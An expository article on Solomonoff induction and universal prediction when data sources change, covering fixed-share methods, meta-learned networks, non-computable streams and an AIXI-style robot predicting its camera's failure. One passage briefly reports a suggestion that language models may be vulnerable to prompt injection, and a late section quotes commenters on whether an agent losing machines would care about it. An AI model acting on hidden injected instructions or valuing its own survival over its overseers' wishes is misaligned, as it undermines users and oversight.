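Dominance extends these results to M. Each method is a computable predictor, so M needs at most as many bits as that method plus the length of the method's program, apart from a constant. If fixed share takes 500 bits to program, M needs at most about 5,218 bits for the 10,000 flips. That is much better than a fixed coin, but the 500 bits are far more than the 28 that the change itself adds. The program's length matters less with more data, because it is added only once. In ten million flips with 1,000 changes, fixed share would lose about 21,000 bits, and the program would add 500 to that.

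Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a similar result for the number of wrong guesses. Suppose a forecaster who knows both biases and the date of the change guesses 1 or 0 at random with the true probabilities. Its expected number of wrong guesses in the 10,000 flips is 1,800. If K(μ) is 40 bits and we leave out the constant, the normalised universal predictor, guessing in the same way, has an expected excess of at most about 340. The excess grows only with the square root of the forecaster's errors, so in a stream ten times as long, with the same K(μ), the forecaster would make 18,000 errors and the universal predictor at most about 1,030 more.

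The example favors methods that allow for changes, because its change is large and its segments are simple. Veness and colleagues also tested their method on the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of 18 files for comparing data compressors. They substituted their method for the plain KT estimator in an existing compressor. The compressed size of one non-text file fell from 2.39 to 2.25 bits per byte, but that of a book stayed at 2.17.

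### Neural networks trained on changing coins

We can train a neural network on many examples of changing sources instead of programming a method for handling them. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, using streams of 256 coin flips whose bias changed at hidden points. They trained the networks to predict each flip from the earlier ones by reducing the same loss in bits as above.

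In theory, this procedure leads to a Bayesian predictor. The predictor with the lowest expected loss averages over all the sources in the training data, initially weighting each by how often it occurs there, so the training data act as the prior. A network needs some memory to reach this optimum, because the correct weights depend on the flips so far. Even with memory, training isn't guaranteed to find it.

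Genewein and colleagues generated the times of the changes in four ways, two of which matched the assumptions of partition tree weighting and of Willems's method. They tested several recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from step to step, and transformers, which can look back at all earlier symbols. After training on data that suited Willems's method, every network matched it almost exactly. On data that suited partition tree weighting, the best training runs were also nearly optimal, though the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error. When the bias changed at regular intervals, the networks learned the interval and did as well as a KT estimator reset at each change.

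The networks predicted less well under conditions they weren't trained on. On streams of up to 4,096 flips, every network's loss relative to partition tree weighting grew with the length of the stream, though none failed completely. Genewein and colleagues also took networks trained on the partition-tree data and tested them on segments of random length. The networks that had matched partition tree weighting most closely tended to predict worst.

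M gives every computable break some positive weight from the start, however strange the break is, but a trained network isn't guaranteed to do so for breaks that were absent from its training data. Genewein and colleagues offer no formal bounds. They suggest that the same kind of inference may make language models vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides new instructions in a model's input. That is plausible, but experiments with coin flips can't establish it.

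### Changes that keep coming

A single change adds a limited amount to M's total prediction loss, and so does an endless series of changes that follows a simple rule. If a coin's probability of heads switches between 0.9 and 0.1 every 1,000 flips, M eventually predicts when the switches will happen, and later ones add almost no extra loss. With fixed share, each switch continues to add about the same loss, because the method's prior gives a switch the same probability at every step.

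The total loss from unpredictable changes has no such limit. Suppose the coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching before each flip. Even the best predictor then loses up to about 11.4 bits per switch on average, compared with one that knows the switch times in advance, because that is how much information the time of a switch contains. The actual loss is smaller, since noisy flips never reveal the exact time. But it recurs with every switch, so over a million flips, with about 1,000 switches, the total may approach 11,400 bits.

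This does not contradict the bound on M's total error, because the bound compares M with the true probabilities, which don't specify the dates of the switches either. The source μ is the rule "switch with probability 1/1000", which has a short description. Even a predictor that uses this rule gives each switch a probability of only 1/1000. M's probabilities approach that predictor's, and the total difference between them is finite.

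M can still recover more quickly as it learns how often changes occur. In the earlier example, the hypothesis with the correct change was 30 bits behind and needed about 12 flips to catch up. Once M has learned the switching rate, a hypothesis that switches at the current step is only about 10 bits behind and needs about four flips, a delay that no amount of further data can remove.

M's log loss from a change is larger when the change brings new content. If a camera cuts at random times to a new random image of a million bits, each cut adds about a million bits to M's total log loss, however many cuts came before. M can learn how often cuts happen, but earlier images don't help it predict the next one.

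### Why errors need not vanish at every step

Calling the randomly switching coin a "changing" source is imprecise, because its bias changes but its overall statistics may not. If its starting bias is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the coin is stationary, meaning that any given pattern has the same probability at every point in the stream. It is also ergodic, meaning that the frequencies of patterns in a single endless stream converge to those probabilities. We might hope for a predictor that eventually gets close to the true probabilities on every stationary ergodic source, and stays close.

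Ryabko's *Compression-based methods for nonparametric density estimation, on-line prediction, regression and classification* describes a theorem that rules out a predictor whose error converges to zero on every stationary and ergodic source. For every predictor, there is some such source on which its error exceeds a fixed amount infinitely often, with probability 1. The error is the expected number of extra bits needed to encode the next symbol.

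The average error per step can still tend to zero. For example, if a predictor had an error of half a bit at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and none at any other step, its average error would shrink towards zero even though the errors never stopped. Ryabko describes a predictor R whose average error tends to zero on every stationary and ergodic source. R combines a series of counting methods. The simplest counts how often each symbol has occurred, the next keeps a separate count for each possible preceding symbol, and the others do the same for the last two symbols, the last three, and so on. R initially gives about 37% of the weight to the simplest method and 13% to the next, and divides the rest among the others.

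Since R is computable, M's total loss exceeds R's by at most a constant, and this constant divided by the number of steps tends to zero. M's average error therefore also tends to zero on every stationary and ergodic source. Hutter makes the more general point that if some computable predictor's average error tends to zero on a source, so does M's. But this doesn't guarantee a good prediction at any particular step, such as the moment when a sensor fails.

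Ryabko's theorem also applies to M, at least when M is normalised. But M's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1 on every computable source. So if M keeps making errors of a fixed size on a stationary source, no program can calculate that source's probabilities.

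## Streams that no computer program generates

When a thermometer's sensor burns out, its radio may send static instead of a fixed number. Suppose each reading is now a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Almost certainly, no program prints the resulting stream. A fair coin produces any particular infinite stream with probability zero. We can list all programs in order of length, so the streams they print have a total probability of zero.

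M still handles static easily, because its limit on total error depends on the length of the shortest program that calculates the source's probabilities, and for a fair coin that program is very short. If K(μ) is 20 bits and we leave out the constant, the expected total of the squared Hellinger distances is at most 13.9. Hutter and Muchnik show in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (2007) that the probability of the actual total exceeding this limit by c is at most e^(−c/2), so a total above 33.9 has a probability of at most about 1 in 22,000.

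A source is non-computable if no program can calculate its probabilities. For example, a coin's probability of showing a 1 might be a number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A source that always produces the same stream is also non-computable if no program can print that stream. Each of its probabilities is 0 or 1, but no program can calculate them all.

It is impossible to prove from a finite record that a stream is non-computable. A program can always contain the whole record, so at every step, some programs fit the data. If the stream is non-computable, each program that prints a fixed sequence eventually prints a wrong symbol or stops printing. Longer programs and hypotheses that involve chance then remain.

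Hutter thinks we can safely ignore non-computable sources. Finding one in nature would overturn the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that programs can calculate whatever any mechanical process can. Even so, studying such sources shows how much M guarantees when we assume nothing about where the data come from.

### A stream that contradicts M at every step

Putnam's argument uses any computable predictor to construct a stream on which that predictor does badly. For example, Laplace's rule gives a symbol the probability (times it has occurred + 1)/(symbols so far + 2). At each step we choose a symbol to which the rule gives at most one half, and we choose a 0 if there is a tie. Both symbols start at one half, so the first is a 0. The rule then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so we choose a 1. That restores the tie, and we choose a 0 again. The result is 010101…, on which Laplace's rule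 never gives the correct symbol a probability above one half. A very short program prints this stream, so M soon learns to predict it.

Hutter and Muchnik define a stream that does the same to M. Its next symbol is 0 if M gives 0 a probability of at most one half, and 1 otherwise. No program can print this stream. If a program of k bits did, M's errors would add up to at most k ln 2, but every error here is at least one half, so their sum grows without limit. So, unlike Putnam's streams, this is not one the predictor was supposed to learn.

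If we build the stream from the normalised version of M, a forecaster who always guesses the symbol with the higher probability under M is wrong every time, apart from ties. M's probabilities do much better than those guesses. A fair coin gives any string of n symbols a probability of 2^(−n). If the coin's hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, then by dominance M gives the string a probability above 2^(−n−20), so M's total log loss is at most n + 20 bits. The loss is also at least n bits, because each symbol had a probability of one half or less when it arrived.

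M's loss from the contradictions can therefore exceed a coin's by at most 20 bits, however long they go on. M can assign the correct symbol a probability of 25% or less at most 20 times, and 45% or less at most 131 times. In the long run, its probability for the correct symbol approaches one half.

The stream is even random by Per Martin-Löf's standard definition. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a source if it passes every test of randomness that a program can carry out, such as having the right frequency of every pattern. Levin showed that this is equivalent to M's probability for the first n symbols never exceeding the source's by more than a constant factor. Because the adversary contradicts each of M's predictions, M's probability here is at most 2^(−n), which is the probability a fair coin gives. The stream therefore passes every such test for a fair coin, and no program can tell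 it from the static of a burned-out sensor.

### Loss compared with computable predictors

The same argument works with any computable predictor in place of the coin. As with the fixed-share method, M's total log loss exceeds the predictor's by at most the length of the predictor's program plus a constant. This limit holds for every string, whether a program, a person or a non-computable process produced it.

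Hutter considers a coin with a non-computable bias. No hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture M has exactly the right probabilities, but M includes the KT (Krichevsky–Trofimov) estimator, a short program that learns the bias from the counts so far. Over a million flips, the estimator's log loss is at most about 11 bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the bias. If the estimator takes 100 bits to program, M's loss is at most about 111 bits higher than that predictor's, ignoring an additive constant. For a coin with a bias near 0.7, even the predictor that knows the bias loses about 881,000 bits.

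M can do this because a million flips determine the bias only to within about 0.0005, or roughly its first eleven binary digits. A hypothesis whose bias has those eleven digits followed by zeros is computable and predicts almost as well as the true bias. More flips determine more digits, so the bound on M's excess loss grows, but only by about 10 bits between a million flips and a trillion. If the true bias is computable, the excess loss has a fixed limit.

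The same reasoning covers a coin whose bias jumps at times that no program could generate, because the prediction methods for sources that switch are computable too. Hutter's point about average errors also holds for non-computable sources, so M's average error tends to zero if some computable predictor's does. This is weaker than convergence at every step, although *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction may converge even on some non-computable sources.

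### A box that answers halting questions

Suppose a sealed box goes through all programs in order and prints a 1 for each one that eventually halts and a 0 for each one that runs forever. Turing proved that no program can print this stream. M does not include the hypothesis that the box is always right, because no program could calculate what that hypothesis predicts.

M does have hypotheses in which the box runs each program for T steps and prints a 0 if the program is still running. T can be enormous and still have a short description, such as a tower of 2s. Such a hypothesis fits the data until the box prints a 1 for a program that takes more than T steps to halt. Under that hypothesis the 1 is a break, and hypotheses with a larger T gain weight.

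By the general guarantee, M loses at most a constant more than any program that tries to predict the box. For this box we can also limit M's loss directly. A short program can print the first n answers if it contains two numbers, n itself and the number h of these n programs that halt:

1. Run the first n programs in parallel until h of them have halted.
2. The others will never halt, so all n answers are now known.
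3. Print the answers in order.

For a million answers, n takes about 29 bits and h about 20. Ignoring the constant, M's total log loss on those answers is at most 49 bits, so M gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less at most 49 times. M can't replace the box in practice, because no program can calculate M's predictions.

The loss is so small because the million answers contain little information. The box could pack that information more tightly by printing the binary digits of Ω. Ω is the probability that a self-delimiting program halts if coin flips supply its bits. Its first 20 digits are enough to determine which programs of up to 20 bits halt. We run all programs in parallel until the ones that have halted account for the probability given by those digits. Any program of up to 20 bits that is still running will never halt.

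The digits of Ω are Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, so M loses about one bit per digit. M is guaranteed to lose at most a constant number of bits more than any program, so no program can beat a coin on these digits by more than a constant number of bits. A predictor with a halting box would lose nothing, so the gap between its loss and M's would grow by about one bit per digit.

### A pattern inside disorder

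A log might record every reading of a disordered process twice, as in 00 11 00 00 11, so that each even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it. If the readings come from a coin, the whole source is computable and M learns the repetition. But if no program can calculate the probabilities of the readings, the usual convergence theorem does not apply.

The guarantee about total loss also doesn't show that M learns to predict the second copies. A computable predictor that gives each first copy a probability of one half and each second copy a probability of one loses one bit per pair, so M's total loss can't be much higher than that. But if M predicts the first copies better than chance, as it does with the halting answers, it could lose some bits on the second copies and still stay within the limit.

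In 2009, Hutter listed predicting such selected bits as an open problem. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane solved it for the normalised M in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). Suppose a computable rule takes the stream so far and gives either a prediction of the next symbol or no prediction. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions and all are correct, the probability that the normalised M gives to each predicted symbol tends to one, whatever the other symbols are.

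One application is a stream that alternates between images of handwritten characters and their labels. A simple rule may determine the label from the image even if no simple program, or no program at all, describes where the images come from. Similarly, if a log mixes static from a broken microphone with readings from a working clock, the normalised M can still learn to predict the clock's readings.

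The proof compares the programs that break the pattern at a given step with those that continue correctly:

1. If a program breaks the pattern, we can find the first wrong symbol by checking its output against the rule. We can therefore convert it into a program that halts right after that symbol.
2. The total weight of the programs that break the pattern at this step is then at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)), where x is the history followed by the wrong symbol. Replacing the wrong symbol with the correct one changes K by at most a constant.
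3. Along every infinite stream, 2^(−K(x)) becomes a vanishing fraction of M(x), because M also counts programs that go on printing. The weight behind the wrong symbol therefore becomes negligible compared with the weight behind the correct one.

The third step relies on an unpublished result by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, which Lattimore and colleagues cite as a private communication.

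The rule must either predict or decline after every beginning of the actual stream, but it need not do so on other strings. For example, the stream could list programs that each print at least one bit, and follow each program with the first bit of its output. The normalised M learns to predict those output bits. The proof does not cover a rule that runs forever instead of declining. On the halting box's stream, such a rule could run each program and predict a 1 if it halts, but if the program never halts, the rule never stops either. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules of this kind.

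### Why the unnormalised version can fail

Without normalisation, M can fail to learn even the doubled symbols, because it keeps giving a large probability to the stream ending. Lattimore and colleagues first build a string z after which M gives almost no probability to any further symbol. They choose a number n, start with the empty string and calculate improving lower bounds on M. Whenever the bound for the string so far followed by some symbol exceeds 2^(−n), they add the opposite symbol to the string.

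Each addition discards a weight of more than 2^(−n), so there are fewer than 2^n additions. Once they end, the two possible continuations of z have a combined weight of at most 2^(1−n). But the procedure needs only n as input, so M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)). For n = 64, K(n) is about 11 bits, so, ignoring constants, the probability that any symbol follows z is at most about 2^(−52), or one in 4.5 quadrillion. The procedure never outputs a signal that z is complete, because it can't compute whether its estimates will rise later.

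Joining a series of such strings produces an infinite stream on which M's deficit repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 100%. We then print every symbol twice. For each program that prints the original stream up to some symbol and then stops, a slightly longer program prints the doubled stream up to the first copy of that symbol and then stops. The deficit just before a second copy is therefore at least some fixed positive amount infinitely often, so M's probability for the second copy does not tend to one.

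Even then, the probability M assigns to the second copy never falls below some positive constant. The odds against the wrong symbol still grow without limit, so M ranks the two symbols correctly in the long run. M underestimates the correct symbol only because it assigns some probability to the stream ending, which never happens, and normalisation corrects this.

### How quickly the errors shrink

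The 2011 theorem gives no rate at which the errors shrink. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, point out that its proof is also hard to check because it relies on a privately communicated result, of which they could find no public version. Their manuscript from October 2026 gives a different proof and the first bounds on the errors, but other researchers have had little time to examine it.

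A pattern can be described by a k-bit program that decides whether any given string obeys it. At some steps, only one of the two symbols keeps to the pattern. The error at such a step is the probability that the normalised M gives the other symbol. For any power γ greater than 1, the sum of (error)^γ over all these steps is finite and is at most a constant times k^(2γ) · 2^(γk).

If the squares of the errors have a finite sum, the errors must approach zero, but their own sum can still be infinite. For instance, the squares of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to about 1.64, while the sum of the numbers themselves grows without limit.

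Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that no fixed limit on the summed errors covers all the streams that follow a pattern. The pattern can be as simple as "every even-numbered symbol is a 0", with no restriction on the others. For infinitely many strings that follow this pattern, the errors add up to at least a constant times log₂ N/(log₂ log₂ N)², where N is the length of the string. This rules out the limit that Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for, which was proportional to the complexity of the pattern.

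The expression grows extremely slowly. Without its constant, it is about 2 for a string of 2^90 symbols, roughly what the billion-a-second sensor would have sent since the Big Bang, and it reaches 10 only at about 2^1000 symbols. The number of errors in the first N symbols also has an upper bound, proportional to k² · 2^k · (log₂ N)² · (log₂ log₂ N)², so the true worst case lies between the two bounds.

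### The game between Alice and Bob

The proofs turn the question into a game on the branching tree of all strings. Alice gradually places a total weight of 1 on points of the tree. Her weight at a point represents programs that match the stream up to there and then break the pattern. Bob gradually sends a total flow of 1 from the root along the branches. Neither player can take anything back. At each point on a branch, we divide Alice's weight by Bob's flow and raise the result to the power γ. Alice wins if the sum of these numbers along some branch exceeds an agreed limit.

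If Bob has a computable winning strategy, his flow is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. M dominates it, so M's errors are at most a constant times the ratios in the game. A winning strategy for Alice shows instead that M makes large errors on some strings.

In a simpler version of the game, Bob acts whenever Alice's weight exceeds 1/8 of his flow at each of eight points on the same branch. He sends just enough extra flow down the branch to bring one of the eight ratios down to 1/8. Every unit of flow he adds offsets at least one unit of Alice's weight across the eight points. She has only 1 unit of weight in all, so he never needs to add more than 1 unit of flow.

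Ratios above 1/8 can therefore occur at most seven times on a branch, and the same method works for other thresholds. By combining all the thresholds, Bob can keep the sum finite for any power γ above 1. For γ = 1, Alice can make the sum exceed any limit if the strings are long enough.

### Time-limited classifiers

A bound that contains 2^(γk) is useful only for the shortest programs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov get a much better bound for classifiers, which are rules that label each input 0 or 1. Their example is a classifier that separates black-and-white films from colour films. The classifier may be quite simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be very complex, and it isn't clear what "realistic" would mean. The standard bound on M's error requires a program for the films as well as the labels.

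If a k-bit program calculates each label within some computable time limit, then for any sequence of inputs, the sum of (error)^γ over the labels is at most a constant times k^(1+γ) · (log₂ k)^(2γ). The constant depends on γ and the time limit. The table compares the two bounds for squared errors with the standard bound for a stream that is computable as a whole. It omits constants, so only the growth within each column is meaningful.

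| Length of program | Whole stream computable | Time-limited classifier | Any pattern a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 120,000 | 10 billion |
| 20 bits | 14 | 2.8 million | 180 quadrillion |
| 100 bits | 69 | 1.9 billion | about 10^68 |

The improvement comes from an older method called the halving algorithm. There are fewer than 2^k classifiers with programs shorter than k bits. If we follow the majority of those that still fit, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so we make fewer than k mistakes. Bob arranges his flow similarly, in k groups instead of 2^k separate ones. The time limit lets him list the classifiers without waiting forever for a program that never answers. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether general patterns also have a bound that avoids exponential growth.

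The sum of the errors themselves can still exceed any fixed limit, even if the correct label is always 0. M has to predict the films too, so a hypothesis with the right classifier can lose weight to one with the wrong classifier but a better model of films. A predictor that takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels avoids this problem. Its errors on the labels add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, however long the stream runs. AIXI uses a predictor of this kind for its environment.

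### Individual random streams

M can fail to converge on some streams from a computable source, but the total probability of those streams is zero. One might expect every such exception to fail some test of randomness, and textbooks claimed that M converges on every Martin-Löf random stream. Hutter (2003) found a gap in the published proof and asked, in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, whether the claim was true.

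Hutter and Muchnik showed that it is false for some universal semimeasures, meaning lower semicomputable semimeasures with the dominance property. Their counterexample is a stream α that is random for a fair coin. Its nth symbol is 0 if M assigns a total probability of at most 2^(−n) to the stream so far followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. In a sense, α is the first random stream in dictionary order.

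They then define a hypothesis ν that spreads its weight evenly over the streams that come before α in dictionary order. A program can approximate ν from below, because it can approach α from earlier streams. If the next symbol of α is a 0, ν gives it a probability of one, because any stream that matches α up to that point and then has a 1 comes after α and has no weight under ν.

A mixture of 8/9 ν and 1/9 M is still universal, since it is built the same way as the priors favouring a break. Whenever α has a 0 followed by a 1, this mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, although a fair coin gives it 1/2. In a random stream, a 0 followed by a 1 begins at a quarter of all steps, so the mixture's predictions never converge to 1/2. Its total log loss over n symbols still stays within a constant of n bits, because its gains on these 0s and its losses elsewhere nearly cancel.

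This left open whether a better choice of universal prior would avoid the failure. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture* that every universal mixture fails to converge on some stream that is random for a fair coin. Since the M of any universal machine is also a universal mixture, no choice of machine helps. They left open the case of universal semimeasures that are not mixtures.

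Part of the failure again involves the deficit, which is the probability a universal mixture gives to no further symbol arriving. On α, the deficit is at least some fixed positive value at infinitely many steps, so it does not tend to zero. On streams from a computable source, it tends to zero with probability 1.

Real static will not cause this failure, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing any of the exceptional streams. A predictor with a halting box could also calculate α. Lattimore and Hutter cite a result by Miyabe that every universal semimeasure converges on any stream that passes even the randomness tests that use a halting box.

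Hutter and Muchnik constructed a semimeasure, W, that converges on every Martin-Löf random stream from every computable source. It leaves out most of the hypotheses that may stop producing symbols, and it isn't universal. The weights in their construction fall much faster than M's. Hypothesis number 1,000 on their list starts with a weight below 2^(−1000), while M gives a typical hypothesis at that position a weight between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, apart from constants. If that hypothesis alone correctly predicted a break, a predictor with their weights would need about 1,000 bits of evidence to recover, while M would need between 10 and 17.

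## Predicting the failure of one's own sensors

A failing camera usually sends a black image, repeats its last frame or sends static. The agent keeps running and still receives a frame at every step, so each of these failures is an ordinary continuation of the stream. Very short programs can produce the black or repeated frames and compute the probabilities of static.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. People often assert that such an agent must misjudge its own place in the world, and Wyeth and Hutter examine which of these failures they can prove. A broken camera is one of the easier cases, because the failure shows up on the screen. If the screen went dark after an earlier blow to the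 character's head, the player can expect the same after another blow.

### A hammer at step one million

Suppose a robot receives one frame per second from its only camera. After about a million frames, or nearly twelve days, someone swings a hammer at the lens. The image has never gone black.

As with a stop at step one million, a hypothesis that specifies when the blackout happens typically needs 20 to 29 extra bits, so the odds against it are between a million and 540 million to one.

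A program can specify a break by its trigger instead of its step number. If "the image goes black when a hammer hits the lens" adds 10 bits to a program, the odds against it are only 1,024 to 1. The trigger can be this short only if the program already models hammers and lenses to predict the video, because defining a hammer from raw pixels would take far more than 10 bits.

Static needs a separate calculation, because no particular frame of static is likely. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) uses this fact in an argument about Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance out of random matter. Someone who might be such a brain could expect to see only random radiation from the next moment on. M gives this a much lower probability than a continuation of ordinary experience, because the radiation would have no algorithmic connection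 to anything the person had seen before. *Mind before matter* (2018) likewise concludes that Solomonoff induction would never make such a sudden change seem likely.

To find the probability that a camera will show static, we add up the probabilities of all possible frames of static. Suppose a frame has a million pixels, and a hypothesis predicts that each will be black or white with equal probability. Each particular frame then has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000) under that hypothesis, but there are 2^1,000,000 such frames, so their probabilities sum to 1. Static of some kind is therefore as probable as the hypothesis itself. The hypothesis is very improbable if it has to specify the date when the static starts, but if it uses the hammer as the trigger instead, static could be as probable as a black image.

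### Learning from precedents

Without a precedent, the predictor assigns a probability of only about 1 in 1,000 to a blackout after the hammer blow. Suppose someone replaces the camera after each blackout. Under the "chance" hypothesis, every frame has a 1 in 1,000 probability of starting a blackout, with or without a hammer. Under the "hammer" hypothesis, which is 10 bits longer, a blow causes a blackout with probability 90%, and everything else stays the same. Each blow followed by a blackout then shifts the odds toward the "hammer" hypothesis by a factor of 900, or nearly 10 bits.

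| Blackouts after a blow so far | Odds between the hypotheses | Probability of a blackout at the next blow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 for chance | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 for chance | 42% |
| 2 | 791 to 1 for hammer | 89.9% |
| 3 | about 710,000 to 1 for hammer | 90.0% |

Two broken cameras are enough to make the third failure predictable. A blow that does no damage shifts the odds the other way by about 3.3 bits, which offsets a third of the shift from one broken camera. Hypotheses that give only the date of one camera's failure gain no support from these events, since that date doesn't determine when the next camera will fail.

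The precedents can involve objects other than hammers. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia argues that if a Solomonoff inductor sees eight dangerous things, it will predict the ninth quite well. The critic objects that the agent in their example learns about danger from punishments, so it learns what its programmers consider dangerous. This objection doesn't apply to a broken camera, because the blackout appears in the data whether or not a programmer notices it. If a hammer, a brick and a slammed door have each broken a camera, one condition about hard blows to the glass may take fewer bits than three separate triggers, and it also covers a falling anvil.

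A manual can replace some of the precedents. Suppose the robot has scanned its manual into its data and has since tested twenty of the manual's claims about the battery, the zoom and so on, all of which were correct. If each claim would have had an even chance of being wrong had the text had nothing to do with the hardware, the tests are 20 bits of evidence for a connection. The next claim is that a smashed camera sends black frames. A program that makes the manual wrong about this claim alone has to specify which of the twenty-one claims is wrong, which takes about 4.4 bits, so the odds that the claim is correct are about 21 to 1.

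An agent with several bodies can gather precedents by losing some of those bodies. In a reply to *The Problem with AIXI*, the commenter itaibn0 imagines an AIXI agent that runs on several machines in different places and shares data between them. Whenever it loses a machine, it can no longer see or act at that location. Another commenter, lmm, agrees that the agent could learn this. If its view of New York goes black when one building is destroyed, the agent can infer from other evidence that New York still exists, and it can expect the destruction of similar buildings elsewhere to have the same effect. But lmm doubts that the agent would care, while itaibn0 thinks it should care exactly as much as the loss hinders its goals.

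Wyeth and Hutter prove that an agent can learn such regularities in the long run. They apply Lattimore and colleagues' results on selected bits to "joint AIXI", a variant that uses one universal prior to predict both its observations and its own actions. If a deterministic rule fixes the observations given the actions, the normalised version learns to predict them, whatever the actions are. So if hitting a camera with a hammer always blacked it out, a robot with an endless supply of cameras would learn to expect this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would predict the first blackout.

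### Why a simulated world predicts the dark

The best argument for predicting the first blackout starts from a program that simulates the room, the robot and the camera as physical objects, then uses a read-out rule to pick out the robot's data. The hypotheses considered so far instead add the blackout to a program that would otherwise keep showing the room. *Mind before matter* illustrates the simulation approach with a run of Conway's Game of Life and a "locator function", a computable rule that picks the observer's data out of the grid.

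Hutter argues in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) that a theory of the universe makes no useful predictions until we add a description of the observer. For example, a short program can print every binary string, and its output includes every video that any camera could record. But the instructions for finding one video in that output are about as long as the video. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarises Hutter's criterion as minimising the combined length of the theory and the instructions for locating the observer.

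Suppose the read-out rule is "show the signal the camera sends". When the simulated hammer smashes the simulated sensor chip, the signal stops and the image goes black. Neither the physics nor the rule needs a special case for hammers. To keep showing the room, the program would need an exception that detects the blow and calculates what an undamaged camera would have seen. If the exception takes 15 bits, the odds are about 33,000 to 1 in favour of a black image, even though no camera has ever failed in the robot's data.

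A program that simulates physics is much longer than one that only describes typical images, but it can make up the difference by predicting the video better. If the simulator is 100,000 bits longer but needs one bit less to encode each frame, the two descriptions of the video, counting both program and encoded frames, are the same length after 100,000 frames. After a million frames, the simulator's description is 900,000 bits shorter.

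The predictor doesn't have to assume that it is part of a physical world, and *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) drops that assumption. If an agent's observations follow a simple computable distribution, some short program generates them, and the agent can still treat that program's computation as an external world. In the paper's example, a model of a brick falling towards someone's foot explains both the pain and the sight of something red. A model of a brick falling towards a camera could explain a black image in the same way.

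Bensinger's critic denies that this kind of program would win, again because a simpler one could fit the past data equally well and then make unrealistic predictions. The commenter Cyan expects it to win because the predictor discards most unrealistic programs as it learns how the world works, and any that remain need extra bits to make an exception for one particular piece of hardware. Another commenter, itaibn0, replies that every hypothesis has to treat that hardware as special, because the agent's data come from it. Cyan answers that the agent can learn this connection from data, whereas the exception would be false.

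Who is right depends on the read-out rule. If the rule refers to the camera's signal, the blackout follows from the physics and Cyan's argument works. If it refers to something that survives the blow, the program can keep showing the room without a special exception.

According to a comment by Wyeth, Hutter thinks the problem will not matter in practice, because an agent can learn about its hardware by watching itself act. For instance, when it writes on paper, its camera shows the hand and the pen. It could also study the camera in a mirror. The agent would learn how cameras work and where its own camera is, but several read-out rules would still fit everything it had seen.

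### Read-out rules that agree until the blow

The table lists five rules that could produce the same million frames. The last column covers a milder accident, in which someone unplugs the camera from the computer.

| What the rule reads | After the hammer blow | After someone pulls out the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the place where the sensor chip was | The room, perhaps more clearly | The room |
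| Signal leaving the camera | Black | The room |
| Signal arriving at the computer | Black | Black |
| Latest image in the computer's memory | The last frame, frozen | The last frame, frozen |
| Output of the nearest working camera | The view from another camera | The room |

Under the first rule, an agent that has always seen a laboratory will probably expect to go on seeing it after an anvil has smashed its body. If it has noticed grit on its lens, it may even expect a clearer view once the lens is gone. Bensinger's critic considers such a prediction possible. It would be wrong, but the robot's million frames wouldn't contradict it.

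As long as two rules produce the same frames, the odds between them depend only on their lengths. Suppose the rule for light at a place takes 50 bits and the rule for the signal arriving at the computer takes 54. If these are the only two candidates, the predictor assigns probability 94% to the image continuing to show the room. If we swap the lengths, it assigns 94% to a black image. *An Introduction to Induction from an AIT View* describes an older version of the problem, Leibniz's remark that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points.

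Nobody has shown which rule is shorter on a reasonable universal machine. A fixed place sounds simple if the camera is bolted to a wall, but a robot's camera moves, so the rule has to follow some object, such as the robot's head. That rule may be no shorter than one that reads a signal. The wrong prediction is still possible, though, because a rule that gives the light reaching a point on the front of the head would still show the room after the camera is gone.

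### Small faults as evidence

The two rules produce different frames when the camera itself affects the image. Suppose that the image becomes grainier whenever the sensor chip warms up. A program that reads the camera's signal gets the grain from its simulation of the chip. A program that reads light at a place needs extra instructions to add the grain, or it predicts the frames badly. If those instructions take 30 bits, the program that reads light goes from 4 bits shorter than the other to 26 bits longer. The odds are then about 67 million to 1 in favour of the program that reads the signal, which predicts a black image after the blow.

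An example from the commenter laofmoonster shows why the place rule can still survive. AIXI holds a magnifying glass in front of its camera and sees the world upside down. By experimenting, it finds that gravity hasn't changed and that the glass has flipped the image. The commenter then asks what distinguishes reading glasses from retinas. A program can treat a lens as an object in the world or as a correction in the read-out rule, and both versions can fit the data. But if the robot ever sees its camera in a mirror, the program has to simulate the camera anyway, so a separate correction describes the same lens twice.

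Engineers can also create small faults deliberately. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia suggests teaching the agent about its hardware through barely safe changes, such as a magnet on a fuse that slows its right arm. Engineers could similarly test the camera by unplugging its cable for a second. If the image goes black, that eliminates every rule in the table except the one for the signal arriving at the computer.

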